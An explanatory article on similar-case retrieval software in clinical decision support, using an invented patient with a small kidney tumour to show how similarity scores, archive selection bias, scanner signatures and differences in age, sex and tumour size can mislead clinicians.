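# Similar-case retrieval in clinical decision support: anchoring, mismatched patients and unverified treatment outcomes

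## What similar-case retrieval is and why clinicians want it

Similar-case retrieval is a form of clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians information about a particular patient while they decide what to do. Similar-case retrieval software searches an archive of past patients for those most like the current one and shows them in ranked order, usually with their diagnoses and sometimes with their treatments and outcomes. In radiology it is often called content-based image retrieval, because the search starts from an image rather than typed keywords. Newer versions search whole medical records. The current patient is called the query patient, and each past patient the search returns is called a retrieved case.

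### From a scan to a ranked list

In this invented example, a 41-year-old woman has a scan for another reason, and it shows a 2.1 cm tumour in one of her kidneys. Nobody yet knows whether it is cancer. Her doctors could remove it, sample it with a needle first, or leave it alone and repeat the scan in some months. Her hospital has software that can search its archive of earlier kidney tumours.

The software first turns the patient's scan or record into an embedding, a list of numbers that a trained model produces to represent it. Iglesias, Talavera and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Model for Tumoral Clinical Decision Support Systems*, did this for brain tumours, reducing slices of a magnetic resonance scan to 500 numbers. They trained one network both to rebuild the picture from those numbers alone, so that the embedding would preserve the anatomy, and to detect whether the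 picture contained a tumour, so that it would also preserve information about the disease. Written records can be embedded too. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) embedded each patient's full clinical note, splitting any note too long for the model into chunks and averaging the chunks' embeddings.

Some systems use numbers that a doctor could read. *Deep-learning-based 3D content-based image retrieval system on chest HRCT* (Oosawa, Kurosaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype from Fujifilm and several Japanese hospitals that labels the tissue in a lung scan by type of abnormality, then calculates how much of each lung region each abnormality fills, as a percentage. The regions range from the whole lung down to 24 small zones. The resulting list serves the same purpose as an embedding, but each entry has a name, such as the share of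 one zone that shows honeycombing (clusters of small cysts in scarred lung).

The system then measures how far the new patient's list of numbers lies from the list it already holds for each patient in the archive. Iglesias and colleagues used straight-line distance. The study of clinical notes used cosine similarity, which is higher when two lists point in more similar directions, and took the five patients who scored highest. A system may also narrow the search before ranking patients. For example, when the brain-tumour network was at least 90% confident that a query image showed a tumour, it searched only among other tumour images.

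The last step is the display. In the prototype that Oosawa and colleagues built, small pictures of the retrieved scans appear in order of similarity, and a double click opens any of them beside the query scan. For the woman with the kidney tumour, suppose the software also pulls the matching records, and the screen shows this:

| Case | Patient | Tumour size | Diagnosis | Treatment | Last recorded outcome | Similarity score |
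|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Woman, 41 | 2.1 cm | Unknown | Undecided | – | – |
| 1 | Man, 68 | 5.4 cm | Clear cell cancer | Removal of whole kidney | Well at 3 years | 0.93 |
| 2 | Man, 71 | 4.9 cm | Clear cell cancer | Removal of whole kidney | Well at 2 years | 0.92 |
| 3 | Man, 63 | 6.1 cm | Clear cell cancer | Removal of whole kidney | No record after 4 months | 0.91 |
| 4 | Woman, 66 | 3.0 cm | Clear cell cancer | Removal of part of kidney | Well at 5 years | 0.90 |
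| 5 | Woman, 44 | 2.3 cm | Benign tumour | Removal of part of kidney | – | 0.88 |

Clear cell cancer is the most common kidney cancer. The similarity score in the last column measures only how close two embeddings are, so a score of 0.93 does not mean that the woman has a 93% chance of sharing the first man's diagnosis.

### What the clinician gets back

Products called retrieval tools differ considerably in what they return, and a clinician needs different evidence before relying on each kind.

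An image search returns pictures with diagnoses attached. For the 41-year-old woman, it would show five kidney scans, four labelled as cancer and one as benign. The radiologist decides which ones resemble her scan and makes the diagnosis. *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system on the interpretation* explains that the past cases may come from the hospital's own image store or from an online collection. Some systems also link to teaching material about the diseases in the list.

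A record search also returns treatments and outcomes, which bear on what to do next. In *VISTA Architect*, Kiiskinen, Fries and colleagues (2026) describe a record search they built at Stanford for tumour boards, the meetings at which surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists agree on a plan for a patient with cancer. Their archive holds 1,180 patients with cancers of the chest. The search first keeps only patients with the same category of cancer who also match on whether it has spread, typically 30 to 500 people. It then scores them separately on the biology of the tumour (above all its mutations), the course of treatment so far, and the wording of the summary note written for the board. It takes the top five patients on each score and removes duplicates, leaving 10 to 15 candidates.

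Up to this point, the Stanford search uses no language model and takes less than a tenth of a second. A language model then reads the candidates' profiles and picks between one and five final matches. For each match, it gives a reason for the choice, the main differences from the query patient, and what happened to that person after the board met. Kiiskinen and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the query patient had lung cancer that had spread, with a mutation in the EGFR gene, and was on a second line of treatment. The filter left 554 people, the scores cut them to 14, and the top match had the same mutation and was at the same stage of treatment. The team calls the module an illustration and "not a final product". Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software, has its own tools based on learning from similar patients, called Best Care Choices and Look-Alikes.

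In other systems, the language model writes the conclusion itself. *Grounded Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Drafting of Radiology Impressions Using Case-Based Similarity Search* (2026) describes a system that finds the most similar past scans, cuts their reports into short snippets, and uses them to draft the "impression", the part of a radiology report that states what the findings mean. If the draft is malformed or strays from the snippets, a simpler program with fixed rules can write the impression instead. HemaGuide, a German system for blood cancers, can draw on more than 2,000 past tumour-board discussions when it writes a treatment recommendation, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *LLM Agent Shows Concordance With Tumor Board Decisions in Hematologic Malignancies* (2026). Combining similar-case retrieval with a language model is fairly new. *MED-COPILOT* (2026), which presents another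 such system, notes that earlier researchers mostly treated patient similarity as a standalone tool for analysis or prediction.

With the first two kinds of product, the woman's doctors see the five cases and have to draw their own conclusion, but with a written recommendation they may read the conclusion first, and some will never open the cases.

### Case-based reasoning

The idea behind similar-case retrieval goes back at least to the 1980s, when artificial intelligence researchers began to build programs that solved a new problem by finding an old one like it. They called this method case-based reasoning. It drew on the work of Roger Schank at Yale, who held that people understand new situations largely by being reminded of earlier ones. Janet Kolodner, in Schank's group, wrote CYRUS, which is usually counted as the first such program. It answered questions about the travels and meetings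 of Cyrus Vance, a former American Secretary of State. Medical programs soon followed. Phyllis Koton's CASEY, at MIT, dealt with heart failure and stored each patient's findings along with the causal explanation of the diagnosis.

Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, gave the method its standard description. Their opening example is a doctor who examines a patient, remembers someone he treated two weeks earlier, and uses that person's diagnosis and treatment to work out what to do now. They assume, they add, that important symptoms prompted the memory and not the colour of the patient's hair. The method then has four steps:

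1. Retrieve the most similar case or cases.
2. Reuse what they contain to propose a solution.
3. Revise the proposal, which means testing it and repairing it if it fails.
4. Retain whatever is likely to help with later problems.

Most of today's clinical products automate little of this scheme beyond the first step, and leave reuse to the clinician or a language model. Aamodt and Plaza expected reuse to involve some adaptation. A program might copy the old solution outright, or alter it to allow for the differences between the two cases. A ranked list contains no such adjustment. If the woman's doctors think a treatment for a 5.4 cm tumour needs changing for a 2.1 cm one, they have to make the change themselves.

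The gap is wider at the third step. In the 1994 scheme, a solution is tested before the program stores it, and when an attempt fails, the program is meant to record the reason so that it doesn't repeat the mistake. A hospital archive keeps a record of what doctors did, whether or not anyone later checked that it was right. It would include case 3 in the table, whose record stops after four months, along with the others.

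The older and newer methods also match patients differently. CASEY indexed patients mainly by the causal states behind their illness, so a match came with some explanation of why the two patients were similar. A match based on embeddings has no such explanation, but the method can be applied more widely because nobody has to write a causal model of kidney cancer before searching thousands of scans.

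### The case for retrieval

Doctors already reason from patients they remember. *Uncovering the Understanding of the Concept of Patient Similarity in Cancer Research*, a review of how cancer researchers use the idea, traces this habit back to Hippocrates. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (Zheng, 2026) gives a modern example, in which a kidney specialist sees a patient's blood tests worsening. She asks which of her earlier patients with similar illnesses and a similar course developed kidney injury, and why, rather than asking for a bare probability. On this view, retrieval extends the way doctors already think. It replaces one person's memory, which is small and favours striking cases, with a search through everyone the hospital has treated.

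Similar-case retrieval ought to help most with rare diseases. Doctors normally choose treatments based on randomised trials, which assign treatments to patients by chance, but these trials need many patients and rare diseases have few. A specialist may also see only a handful of comparable patients in a whole career. Rarity makes diagnosis harder too. *AI co-pilot*, an article on image search for rare lung diseases, reports that even idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, the most common scarring disease of the lung, is often misdiagnosed, and that treatment starts a median of one year late. Radiologists can search reference collections by hand, but this is slow.

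Archives also contain few patients with rare diseases. Of the 1,180 patients in the Stanford collection, 34 had mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lung, and filtering by how far the cancer had spread splits them into still smaller groups. A search that takes the nearest five cases will return five people even if none of them closely resembles the patient. Pooling the archives of many hospitals would help, but someone would have to organize it.

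Another argument for retrieval is that clinicians can check similar cases more easily than the risk scores much medical software produces. A doctor who doubts a 12% chance of kidney failure has little to examine. Zheng points out that a doctor can count past patients, split them by age or treatment, look at how each of them fared, and exclude those who do not belong. Oosawa and colleagues make a similar claim for images. They believe their system avoids the "black box" problem, in which nobody can follow how the software reached its answer, because it shows scans and leaves the classifying to the person reading them.

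That is only partly right. The woman's doctors can see at once that case 1 is a 68-year-old man, which a risk score would not have shown them. But they cannot see why the software ranked him first or which patients it passed over. The ranking still comes from a model, and in most systems the numbers behind it are unlabelled. Zheng's own proposal demands more than a list of nearest neighbours. It calls for groups of patients defined by an explicit membership rule that a clinician can challenge. Other researchers have yet to test the proposal's five hypotheses.

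In March 2026 Joyce Yan-Ran Wang, a biomedical engineer at the University of Michigan, and her colleagues brought several of these arguments together in *Nature Reviews Cancer*. Their article is a perspective, which argues a position and does not report an experiment, and Wang calls it "essentially a call to action". They start from the workload of tumour boards, according to University of Michigan's *AI-powered “smart patient retrieval” could transform tumor board decision-making* (2026). Boards now have to consider genetic panels, several kinds of imaging, pathology and long treatment histories, often for the patients who need the most careful discussion. Wang and her colleagues propose software that learns a joint representation of all these data, uses it to find similar past patients, and shows their treatments and outcomes. They want to formalise a phrase oncologists use among themselves,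 "I had a similar patient who…". They also see a use in clinical trials, where a broader search might find people with rare mutations whom narrow rules based on a few biomarkers can miss.

Wang and colleagues warn that similarity inside a model does not automatically amount to clinical relevance, and that the retrieved outcomes reflect how doctors happened to treat people, without the controls of an experiment. For the first problem, they suggest training the models to take outcomes into account, correcting the results with clinicians' feedback, and searching in two stages so that firm clinical requirements are applied before any learned similarity. The Stanford group built roughly this kind of two-stage search. Wang and colleagues also want human review of the results, estimates of uncertainty, checks for bias and a record of what the system did. These measures would make a search safer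 to use, but the outcomes would still come from ordinary treatment records, so the second warning applies even to a system that adopts them all.

Similar cases could mislead the 41-year-old woman's doctors in three ways. Four cancers at the top of the screen can make cancer seem more likely than her own scan justifies. The cases can also differ from her in ways that matter, since the first three are men over 60 with tumours more than twice as wide as hers. Finally, the recorded outcomes do not show that the treatments worked, because nobody knows how the man who is well three years after losing a kidney would have done with a smaller operation or none.

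## What a similarity score measures and what it leaves out

The 0.93 beside the first man on the woman's list comes from a short calculation on two lists of numbers. Suppose the hospital's model used only three numbers, each with a name: how brightly the tumour shows up after an injection of contrast dye (out of 10), how sharp its edge is (out of 10), and its width to the nearest centimetre.

| | Brightness | Edge | Width |
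|---|---|---|---|
| Query patient | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Case 1 (man, 68, cancer) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Case 5 (woman, 44, benign) | 2 | 7 | 2 |

Cosine similarity, a common score, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the total by the length of each list. A list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

similarity(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃) / (length of a × length of b)

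For the woman and case 1, the products add up to 30 + 30 + 10 = 70. The two lengths are √76 (about 8.72) and √75 (about 8.66), and their product is about 75.5. Dividing 70 by 75.5 gives 0.93. For case 5, the same steps give 58 / 65.8, or 0.88. Nearest-neighbour ranking repeats this for every patient in the archive, sorts the results and shows the top few.

The score is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, so it compares their directions and ignores their lengths. A tumour with the numbers 9, 9 and 3 would score a perfect 1 against the woman's, although it is 50% wider. The straight-line distance between them, the other common measure, would be greater than zero.

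Recording the width in half-centimetres doubles the third number in every row. Case 1 drops to 0.87 and case 5 rises to 0.90, so the benign tumour now ranks above the cancer, although the patients are the same. In a real system, these weights come from training and depend on what the model was learning to do. The size of the score also means little by itself. *RadIR* (2025), a search system for chest images, treats exact similarity values as unnecessary and aims only for the correct order.

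### Similar in what respect?

In *Brain Tumor Image Retrieval via Multitask Learning*, Pisov, Makarchuk and colleagues (2018) tested how much the training task matters. They trained the same kind of network several times, on different tasks, using brain scans from 989 patients at a radiosurgery centre. Each time, they used a tumour's five nearest neighbours to predict its type, position and size.

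When a network was trained only to classify tumour type, the neighbours it retrieved gave the right type 86% of the time, but their sizes were typically off by 3.3 mm. Training it to trace the tumour's outline as well halved the size error to 1.7 mm and hardly changed the accuracy on type, but accuracy on brain region fell from 49% to 39%. A network trained only on region got it right 70% of the time and did worse on type. Training on everything at once produced a compromise. The test set had only about 200 scans, so small differences mean little, but the large ones make it hard to speak of the most similar tumour without adding "in type" or "in size". Pisov and colleagues themselves call defining similarity between two tumours "ill-posed".

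Silva, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022) write in *Computer-aided diagnosis through medical image retrieval in radiology* that most systems find the most similar image, which may not show the most similar disease or the same severity.

Zheng extends the argument to whole medical records. A single embedding combines a patient's age, blood tests, drugs, vital signs and notes into one list of numbers, which fixes what counts as similar before anyone asks a clinical question. Zheng gives the example of a 75-year-old woman taking diuretics. The past patients who best indicate her risk of sudden kidney injury may not be the ones who best indicate her risk of heart failure.

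The woman with the kidney tumour has the same problem. To judge whether she has cancer, her doctors want past tumours that looked like hers. To choose between an operation and repeat scans, they want past patients who faced a similar choice, which means also matching on the tumour's location, how well the other kidney works, and life expectancy. A man whose tumour looks identical could help with the diagnosis but not with the treatment decision. A search with one fixed embedding returns the same five people for both questions. Filtering by age, sex and tumour size helps, but someone first has to decide which filters suit the question. *RadIR* offers another partial solution by letting the user name an anatomical structure and rank the archive by resemblance in that structure alone.

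Zheng proposes returning defined groups of patients, or cohorts, which the model learns alongside its embedding. Each cohort has a clinical label, and every patient gets a probability of belonging to each one. For a new patient, the software still finds the nearest neighbours, but uses them to identify a cohort and then reports the cohort's size and its members' outcomes. In Zheng's illustration, a cohort has 412 earlier patients, 78% of whom developed the complication within 48 hours. A clinician could narrow the cohort, for example to people with at least stage 3 kidney disease, and see new figures almost at once. If the cohort is too small, the software makes no prediction and leaves the decision to the clinician.

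The training also changes so that it separates patients who looked alike on arrival but had different outcomes, such as two people with the same illnesses, only one of whom later developed kidney injury. Ordinary training isn't specifically designed to separate such patients.

Zheng describes a plain list of nearby patients as "a debugging tool" and a cohort as clinical evidence. That seems harsh, since a doctor can read the rows in the list, and the criticism partly applies to Zheng's own proposal, whose lookup still starts from a single embedding. However, the proposal does give the clinician a denominator, which a five-row list does not, and it allows the software to return no result.

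### How researchers score a search

Researchers commonly judge a search by its precision at k, the share of the top k results that have the same label as the query. The woman's list has four clear cell cancers and one benign tumour. If surgeons remove her tumour, the list's precision at 5 will be 0.8 if the tumour turns out to be clear cell cancer, but only 0.2 if it is benign, like case 5. To score the whole system, researchers average precision over many queries with known diagnoses.

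That average is hard to interpret without a baseline. If 80% of the tumours in an archive are clear cell cancer and the rest are benign, and the queries have the same proportions, five cases picked at random would score 0.68 on average. Software that returned five cancers for every query, whatever the scan showed, would score 0.80.

Precision also doesn't measure anything about treatment. Precision at 5 uses only the diagnosis column, so it would stay the same if the treatments in the woman's table were shuffled so that the man with the 5.4 cm tumour had only part of his kidney removed and the woman with the benign tumour lost all of hers. It would also stay the same if every patient on the list had died of the operation. A developer who wants to show that a search helps with treatment needs a different test.

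Precision also doesn't measure what the search missed. Recall, the share of all relevant cases that the search returns, is much harder to measure because somebody has to find the cases that should have been there. In *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor*, Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem for software that searches a single patient's record. They argue that a doctor can check a statement on the screen against its source but has nothing to check when the software leaves something out. When the lead author interviewed eight clinicians for another study, all eight raised invented facts as a worry, but none had thought seriously about omissions until the interviewer prompted them.

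Searches across patients have the same difficulty. If the archive contains a 39-year-old woman with a 2 cm tumour and the search ranks her twelfth, doctors who look only at the top five results will not see her case.

### Whether experts agree on what is similar

An image search can be tested by whether its results share a diagnosis with the query image. It can also be tested by whether people think the images look alike, though they often disagree.

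Faruque, Antani and colleagues showed ten volunteers two pairs of liver scans at a time and asked which pair was more alike (*Image Similarity Ranking of Focal Computed Tomography Liver Lesions*). They repeated this until each volunteer had ranked all 45 possible pairings of ten images. They compared the volunteers' rankings using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. Tau between two volunteers ranged from 0.21 to 0.69, with a median of 0.37. At the median, two volunteers agree on which of two pairings is more alike a little over two-thirds of the time, compared with half by chance.

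Part of the problem was that the volunteers were not always looking at the same thing. On the images where they drew the tumour's edge in the same place, the median rose to 0.58. Only two of the ten had medical training, so the experiment doesn't show how specialists would do.

Specialists also disagree about similarity. In *Analysis of perceived similarity between pairs of microcalcification clusters in mammograms*, experienced breast radiologists rated 1,000 pairs of images, each image showing a cluster of tiny calcium deposits. Their ratings correlated only moderately. The researchers also measured how far the radiologists agreed on which images were most similar to a given one, using the Dice coefficient, which expresses the overlap between two lists. If two radiologists each pick five images and three are the same, the coefficient is 0.6. For individual radiologists it was between 0.45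 and 0.64, depending on how strict a cut-off for similarity the researchers used. Averaging over a group of radiologists raised it to between 0.59 and 0.78, which is a good reason not to build a test set on one person's opinion.

The radiologists' choices carried information about the disease. Up to 69% of the images they judged most similar to the query shared its status as benign or malignant, compared with about half expected from random picks in a collection of 110 malignant and 112 benign cases. Even so, nearly a third of the closest matches had the opposite diagnosis, although human experts had chosen them without using an embedding.

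*Evaluation of retrieval accuracy and visual similarity in content-based image retrieval* tested a search system on chest scans of people with obstructive lung disease. Two radiologists rated the top five results for each of 50 queries, with 5 as the best mark. One gave a 4 or 5 to 76% of the results, while the other gave those marks to 53% of the same results. Both radiologists' marks fell from the first result to the third, so the system's ranking partly matched their judgments. But the system would have looked much better if only the first radiologist had rated it.

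A model can get better at search without getting closer to human judgement. *QureRadEmbed* (2026) describes a general embedding model adapted to radiology reports by training on clinical attributes. In one test, radiologists counted the clinically significant errors in one report compared with another. The training raised the rank correlation between cosine similarity and their counts from 0.21 to 0.34, while GREEN, a score designed for judging reports, reached 0.45. In a second test, where people rated how similar two sentences were, the training lowered the correlation from 0.43 to 0.25.

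One way to reduce the disagreement is to say in advance what counts as similar. Shmueli, Bressem and Hope (2026), in *A dataset of clinically similar image pairs from citation-linked case reports*, require two images to share a type of scan, a part of the body and a kind of abnormality, such as an abscess or an aneurysm. They looked for such pairs in published case reports, because a doctor who writes up an unusual patient often cites earlier reports of similar patients. But doctors also cite reports for other reasons. One report of a pituitary tumour cites a report of testicular cancer because both were written with help from ChatGPT. The researchers therefore used language models first to work out why one report cited the other, then to compare the two patients through a series of questions, and finally to match the images by their captions. About 40% of the linked reports yielded at least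 one pair. The dataset, PMC-PaIR, contains 86,144 pairs from 56,013 reports.

A medical physicist and a resident doctor each checked 163 of the pairs. They agreed on 93% before any discussion (kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.70) and eventually accepted 90% as matches. Written criteria probably helped, but the reviewers also had an easier task than the readers in the other experiments, because the pairs had already passed through the matching process and both reviewers could read about the patients.

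Finding these partners by image alone is much harder. Shmueli and colleagues used each of 8,096 test images as a query and ranked the others by cosine similarity. BiomedCLIP, a general medical model, ranked a known partner in the top ten for 21% of queries, and training it on the new pairs raised this to 28%. When the query also included a sentence naming the finding of interest, a version trained for such queries reached 43%. This fits Zheng's argument that a search needs to take the question into account, although the sentence came from the dataset's own description of the matching pair, which made the partner much easier to find. All three figures probably understate how useful the results are, because an image with no recorded link to the query can still resemble it.

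Precision at k also depends on how broad the dataset's labels are. The most common diagnosis label, on 31% of the images, is "mass or lesion", which covers both benign and malignant growths. If a developer scored the woman's search with that label, all five results would match and precision would be 1.0, whether or not she had cancer.

### Who gets into the archive

The software can only show a diagnosis that somebody has established, which for a kidney tumour usually means that a pathologist has examined tissue from it. Patients whose doctors decided to leave the tumour alone and repeat the scan have no such diagnosis, so in this example they are missing from the archive.

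Suppose the hospital has seen 200 people with small kidney tumours. Surgeons operated on 80 of them, and pathologists found cancer in 64. Doctors watched the other 120 without taking tissue, so the archive holds only 80 tumours, of which 80% are cancer. If half of the watched tumours were also cancer, the share among all 200 would be 62%. If only a fifth were, it would be 44%. Nobody at the hospital knows which figure is closer to the truth. The woman should be compared with all 200 patients, because nobody has yet decided whether to operate on her.

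"Four of five were cancer" describes five people the software picked because they resembled her, from a group whose doctors had already judged their tumours worth removing, so it isn't the probability that she has cancer. Even the benign tumour in case 5 is probably in the archive because it looked enough like cancer for someone to operate. A longer list wouldn't help, since all 80 cases together would still give 80%. A cohort of the kind Zheng proposes would have the same problem if it came from the same archive.

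Other collections are skewed in other ways. The mammogram collection was about half malignant because the researchers built it that way. Case reports favour patients who are rare, atypical or hard to diagnose, so PMC-PaIR is valuable for unusual diseases but a poor guide to how common anything is. The gaps in ordinary hospital records can be harder to spot. Zheng points out that a blood test may be missing because a doctor judged that the patient didn't need it, and that a diagnosis may be on file only because billing rules required it. Where the pattern of missing entries helps to predict the outcome, Zheng recommends giving the model that pattern explicitly. Otherwise the model may treat the effects of hospital record-keeping as biological differences between patients.

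The most useful change for the woman would be to add the watched patients to the archive and mark their diagnosis as unknown. A row reading "watched for four years, grew 2 mm, no tissue taken" would not improve precision at k, but it would show her doctors an option missing from their current list.

### Hospital and scanner signatures

Embeddings can also record where an image was made. The best measurements of this come from pathology, where laboratories stain thin slices of tissue and scan them under a microscope. Stains and scanners differ between laboratories. A pathology foundation model, a large model trained on huge numbers of these images so that others can build on its embeddings, may pick up those differences along with the disease.

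In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested how strongly ten pathology models group tissue images by medical centre compared with cancer type. They ran 2,000 small images through the models, covering five cancer types and five centres. For each image, they took the 50 nearest neighbours by cosine similarity and counted how many had the same cancer type and how many came from the same centre. Their robustness index is the first total divided by the second. If 30 of the 50 neighbours share the cancer type and 40 share the centre, the index is 0.75.

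Virchow2 scored 1.2 and was the only model above 1. For the others, an image's neighbours were at least as likely to match it on medical centre as on cancer type. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than the older model it replaced. A simple classifier using only Phikon-v2's embeddings predicted the centre correctly 99% of the time and the cancer type 83% of the time.

This also affected the diagnoses. De Jong and colleagues examined cases where the nearest neighbours voted for the wrong type of cancer. With Phikon-v2, the closest misleading neighbours came from the same medical centre as the image more than 95% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

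Kömen and colleagues later audited 20 models using a version of the index with a maximum of 1. According to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.88, and models trained on more data tended to do better. Kömen and colleagues also tried standardising the stain colours and correcting the embeddings afterwards, but even with both, accuracy dropped from one centre to another.

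Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) reduced the problem considerably in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*. They gave ten models further training designed to make them ignore differences in staining and scanning. The average score rose from 0.72 to 0.87, again out of 1. Phikon-v2 rose from 0.47 to 0.81, but the older Phikon reached only 0.63. On average the models also became slightly better at other tasks, so the correction doesn't seem to have removed useful information. Most of the team work at Waiv, the company that released two of the corrected models.

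Their clearest demonstration used lymph-node tissue from five Dutch hospitals. Before the extra training, Phikon-v2's embeddings clustered by hospital, with no relation to whether the tissue contained cancer. Images from the three hospitals that used the same scanner model formed one cluster, and images from the other two, which each used a different scanner, formed separate clusters. Afterwards, the embeddings clustered by whether the tissue contained cancer and the hospitals were mixed together, even though none of the five had contributed images to the training.

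These figures are for microscope slides, so embeddings of kidney scans would need a separate audit. Radiology has had similar trouble, though. Zheng cites pneumonia detectors that were trained on one hospital's chest X-rays and failed at another. The risk grows when hospitals pool their archives. Suppose the woman had her scan at a cancer centre that shares an archive with three general hospitals. If the embedding encodes which scanner was used, the search will favour the cancer centre's own patients, most of whom have cancer. Before buying the software, a hospital could test for this by counting how often the top five results come from the same scanner as the query and comparing that with the scanner's share of the archive.

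## When retrieved patients differ in age, sex or tumour size

The man at the top of the woman's list is 27 years older, and his tumour was 3.3 cm wider than hers. Her doctors need to know whether either difference makes his case less useful.

A difference between two patients can change how likely each disease is, which treatments are suitable, or how well a treatment works. Statisticians use the term effect modifier for a characteristic that changes how much a treatment helps or harms.

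Many differences do none of these things. To tell which ones do, the doctors can imagine a second patient who matches the woman in everything except the characteristic in question. If they would give that patient the same odds of cancer, offer the same treatments and expect the same benefit from each, they can ignore the difference. Which differences matter, like which patients count as similar, depends on the question the doctors are asking. They also need data to decide, because their guesses about which differences matter can be wrong.

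### Who turns out to have a benign tumour

Surgeons sometimes remove a kidney tumour that looks like cancer on a scan and learn afterwards that it was benign. In *Rate of benign histology after resection of suspected renal cell carcinoma*, Jeong, Han and colleagues (2024) counted how often this happened in 11,529 operations at nine Korean hospitals and Johns Hopkins Hospital in the United States.

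| Tumour width | Benign, Korean hospitals | Benign, Johns Hopkins |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 cm | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| Over 2 and up to 4 cm | 6.0% | 17.0% |
| Over 4 and up to 7 cm | 3.4% | 10.1% |
| Over 7 cm | 4.2% | 5.7% |

The woman's 2.1 cm tumour belongs in the second row and the three men's tumours belong in the third. In both countries, tumours in the second row were about 1.7 times as likely to be benign as those in the third.

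Sex made a bigger difference than age. Of the tumours that surgeons removed from women, 13.9% were benign, compared with 5.5% of those from men, and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for size, age, country and type of surgery. The proportion of benign tumours was almost the same in patients under 65 (8.3%) as in older patients (7.9%). After adjustment, the odds of a benign result fell by about 1% for each year of age.

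Those figures suggest that doctors who only want a diagnosis should worry about differences in size and sex, and much less about age. Van den Brink, Debelle and colleagues (2024) found a different pattern for sex and age in *A National Study of the Rate of Benign Pathology After Partial Nephrectomy*, which examined 3,409 Dutch operations to remove part of a kidney. About 12% of the tumours were benign in both women and men, and the share rose with age, from 8% in patients under 50 to 21% in those aged 80 or over. Smaller tumours were again more likely to be benign.

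Both series found an effect of size, but only one found an effect of sex, and they disagree on the direction of the effect of age. They covered different operations, since Jeong and colleagues also counted removals of the whole kidney, and both included only patients whom surgeons had chosen to operate on. A developer who builds a fixed adjustment for age into a diagnostic search could make the results worse in one of these countries.

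The hospital mattered more than any patient characteristic. At the Korean hospital with three radiologists dedicated to urology, 2.4% of the removed tumours were benign, compared with 24.6% where there were none. Jeong and colleagues also checked whether race could explain the gap between the countries. Among Asian patients treated in the United States, 6 of 38 small tumours were benign (15.8%), which is closer to the 19.6% among other American patients than to the 7.6% in Korea. Thirty-eight patients are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is a reason to be cautious about matching on ethnicity when the difference may come from how a hospital selects patients for surgery.

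### Borrowing the wrong starting point

These shares affect what a scan means. Suppose that a certain pattern on the scan is three times as common in cancers as in benign tumours, and that the woman's scan shows it. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, is simplest when written with odds:

odds of cancer after the scan = odds of cancer before the scan × 3

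Suppose also that 70% of women of her age with a tumour of this size have cancer. The odds before the scan are 70 to 30. Multiplying by 3 gives 210 to 30, or 7 to 1, which is a probability of 87.5%. Now suppose the share is 90% among older men with larger tumours. Their odds before the scan are 90 to 10, and multiplying by 3 gives 270 to 10, or 27 to 1, which is a probability of 96.4%.

If her doctors use the older men's starting probability, the apparent chance that her tumour is benign drops from 12.5% to 3.6%, although her scan is the same. That drop could easily lead them to skip a needle sample they might well have wanted before surgery. The inputs are invented, but 90% is close to the proportion of tumours between 4 and 7 cm at Johns Hopkins that were cancers.

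A retrieval system brings in the 90% through the cases it retrieves, without anyone having to enter it. If the software finds 28 older men whose scans match hers perfectly, about 27 of them will have had cancer. Doctors who read that proportion as her own risk make the same error without doing any arithmetic. A better embedding wouldn't help, because the images already match. The doctors need the starting probability for patients like her, which a short list of similar cases doesn't contain.

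The calculation also assumes that the pattern is equally informative in both groups, which may not be true. Angiomyolipoma, which is more common in women, made up 46% of the benign tumours in the Korean hospitals, and radiologists can often recognise it by the fat it usually contains. At Johns Hopkins, half of the benign tumours were oncocytomas, which radiologists cannot reliably distinguish from one type of kidney cancer on scans. A pattern that is three times as common in cancer as in benign tumours in one group of patients could therefore be a weaker clue in another.

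### Which treatments are open to her

*EAU Guidelines on Renal Cell Carcinoma (RCC)* (Bex, Abu-Ghanem and colleagues, 2026), a short version of the European urologists' guideline, recommends removing only part of the kidney when a tumour is no wider than 7 cm and has not spread beyond the kidney. The three men on the woman's list had tumours between 4.9 and 6.1 cm, and each had a whole kidney removed, which is the most common treatment on her screen. A surgeon following the current recommendation would have tried to save part of the kidney even in these three men, unless the tumour's position or the man's health ruled it out.

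Size also affects whether she can choose active surveillance, in which doctors scan the tumour regularly and treat it if it grows. Bex and colleagues recommend offering this for tumours up to 4 cm when nothing calls for immediate treatment, and their flow chart highlights those under 2 cm. The American recommendations, reproduced in MDCalc's *Renal Mass and Localized Renal Cancer*, also call surveillance an option for small tumours, "especially those <2cm". The woman could therefore reasonably choose it, although her tumour is 1 mm over 2 cm. The men's tumours were too large for surveillance, so even complete records of their care would include no surveillance outcomes.

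Her age is a reason for genetic evaluation. Bex and colleagues list an age of 46 or under among the features that should prompt one, because kidney cancer in a younger person may be hereditary. They also consider surveillance in some situations, including when a patient has a hereditary syndrome. Her doctors would find nothing in the records of three men in their sixties and seventies to remind them to order the evaluation.

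Sex matters for one diagnosis, angiomyolipoma. If her tumour proved to be one, her being a woman of childbearing age would be a reason to treat it, by blocking its blood supply or by removing it while sparing the kidney. The same small tumour in a man of 68 might need no treatment. For cancer, sex is not one of the guideline's criteria for choosing between surveillance and surgery.

Similar tumours can also call for different treatment in old age. For very frail patients who are likely to die of something else, Bex and colleagues recommend watchful waiting, without routine scans. A retrieved 84-year-old woman with a 2.1 cm tumour would match on sex and size, but her doctors might have left the tumour untreated for reasons that don't apply at 41. The abstract of *Optimizing management of small renal masses* lists age, other illnesses, kidney function, life expectancy and the tumour's size,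 growth and position among the factors that should guide the choice.

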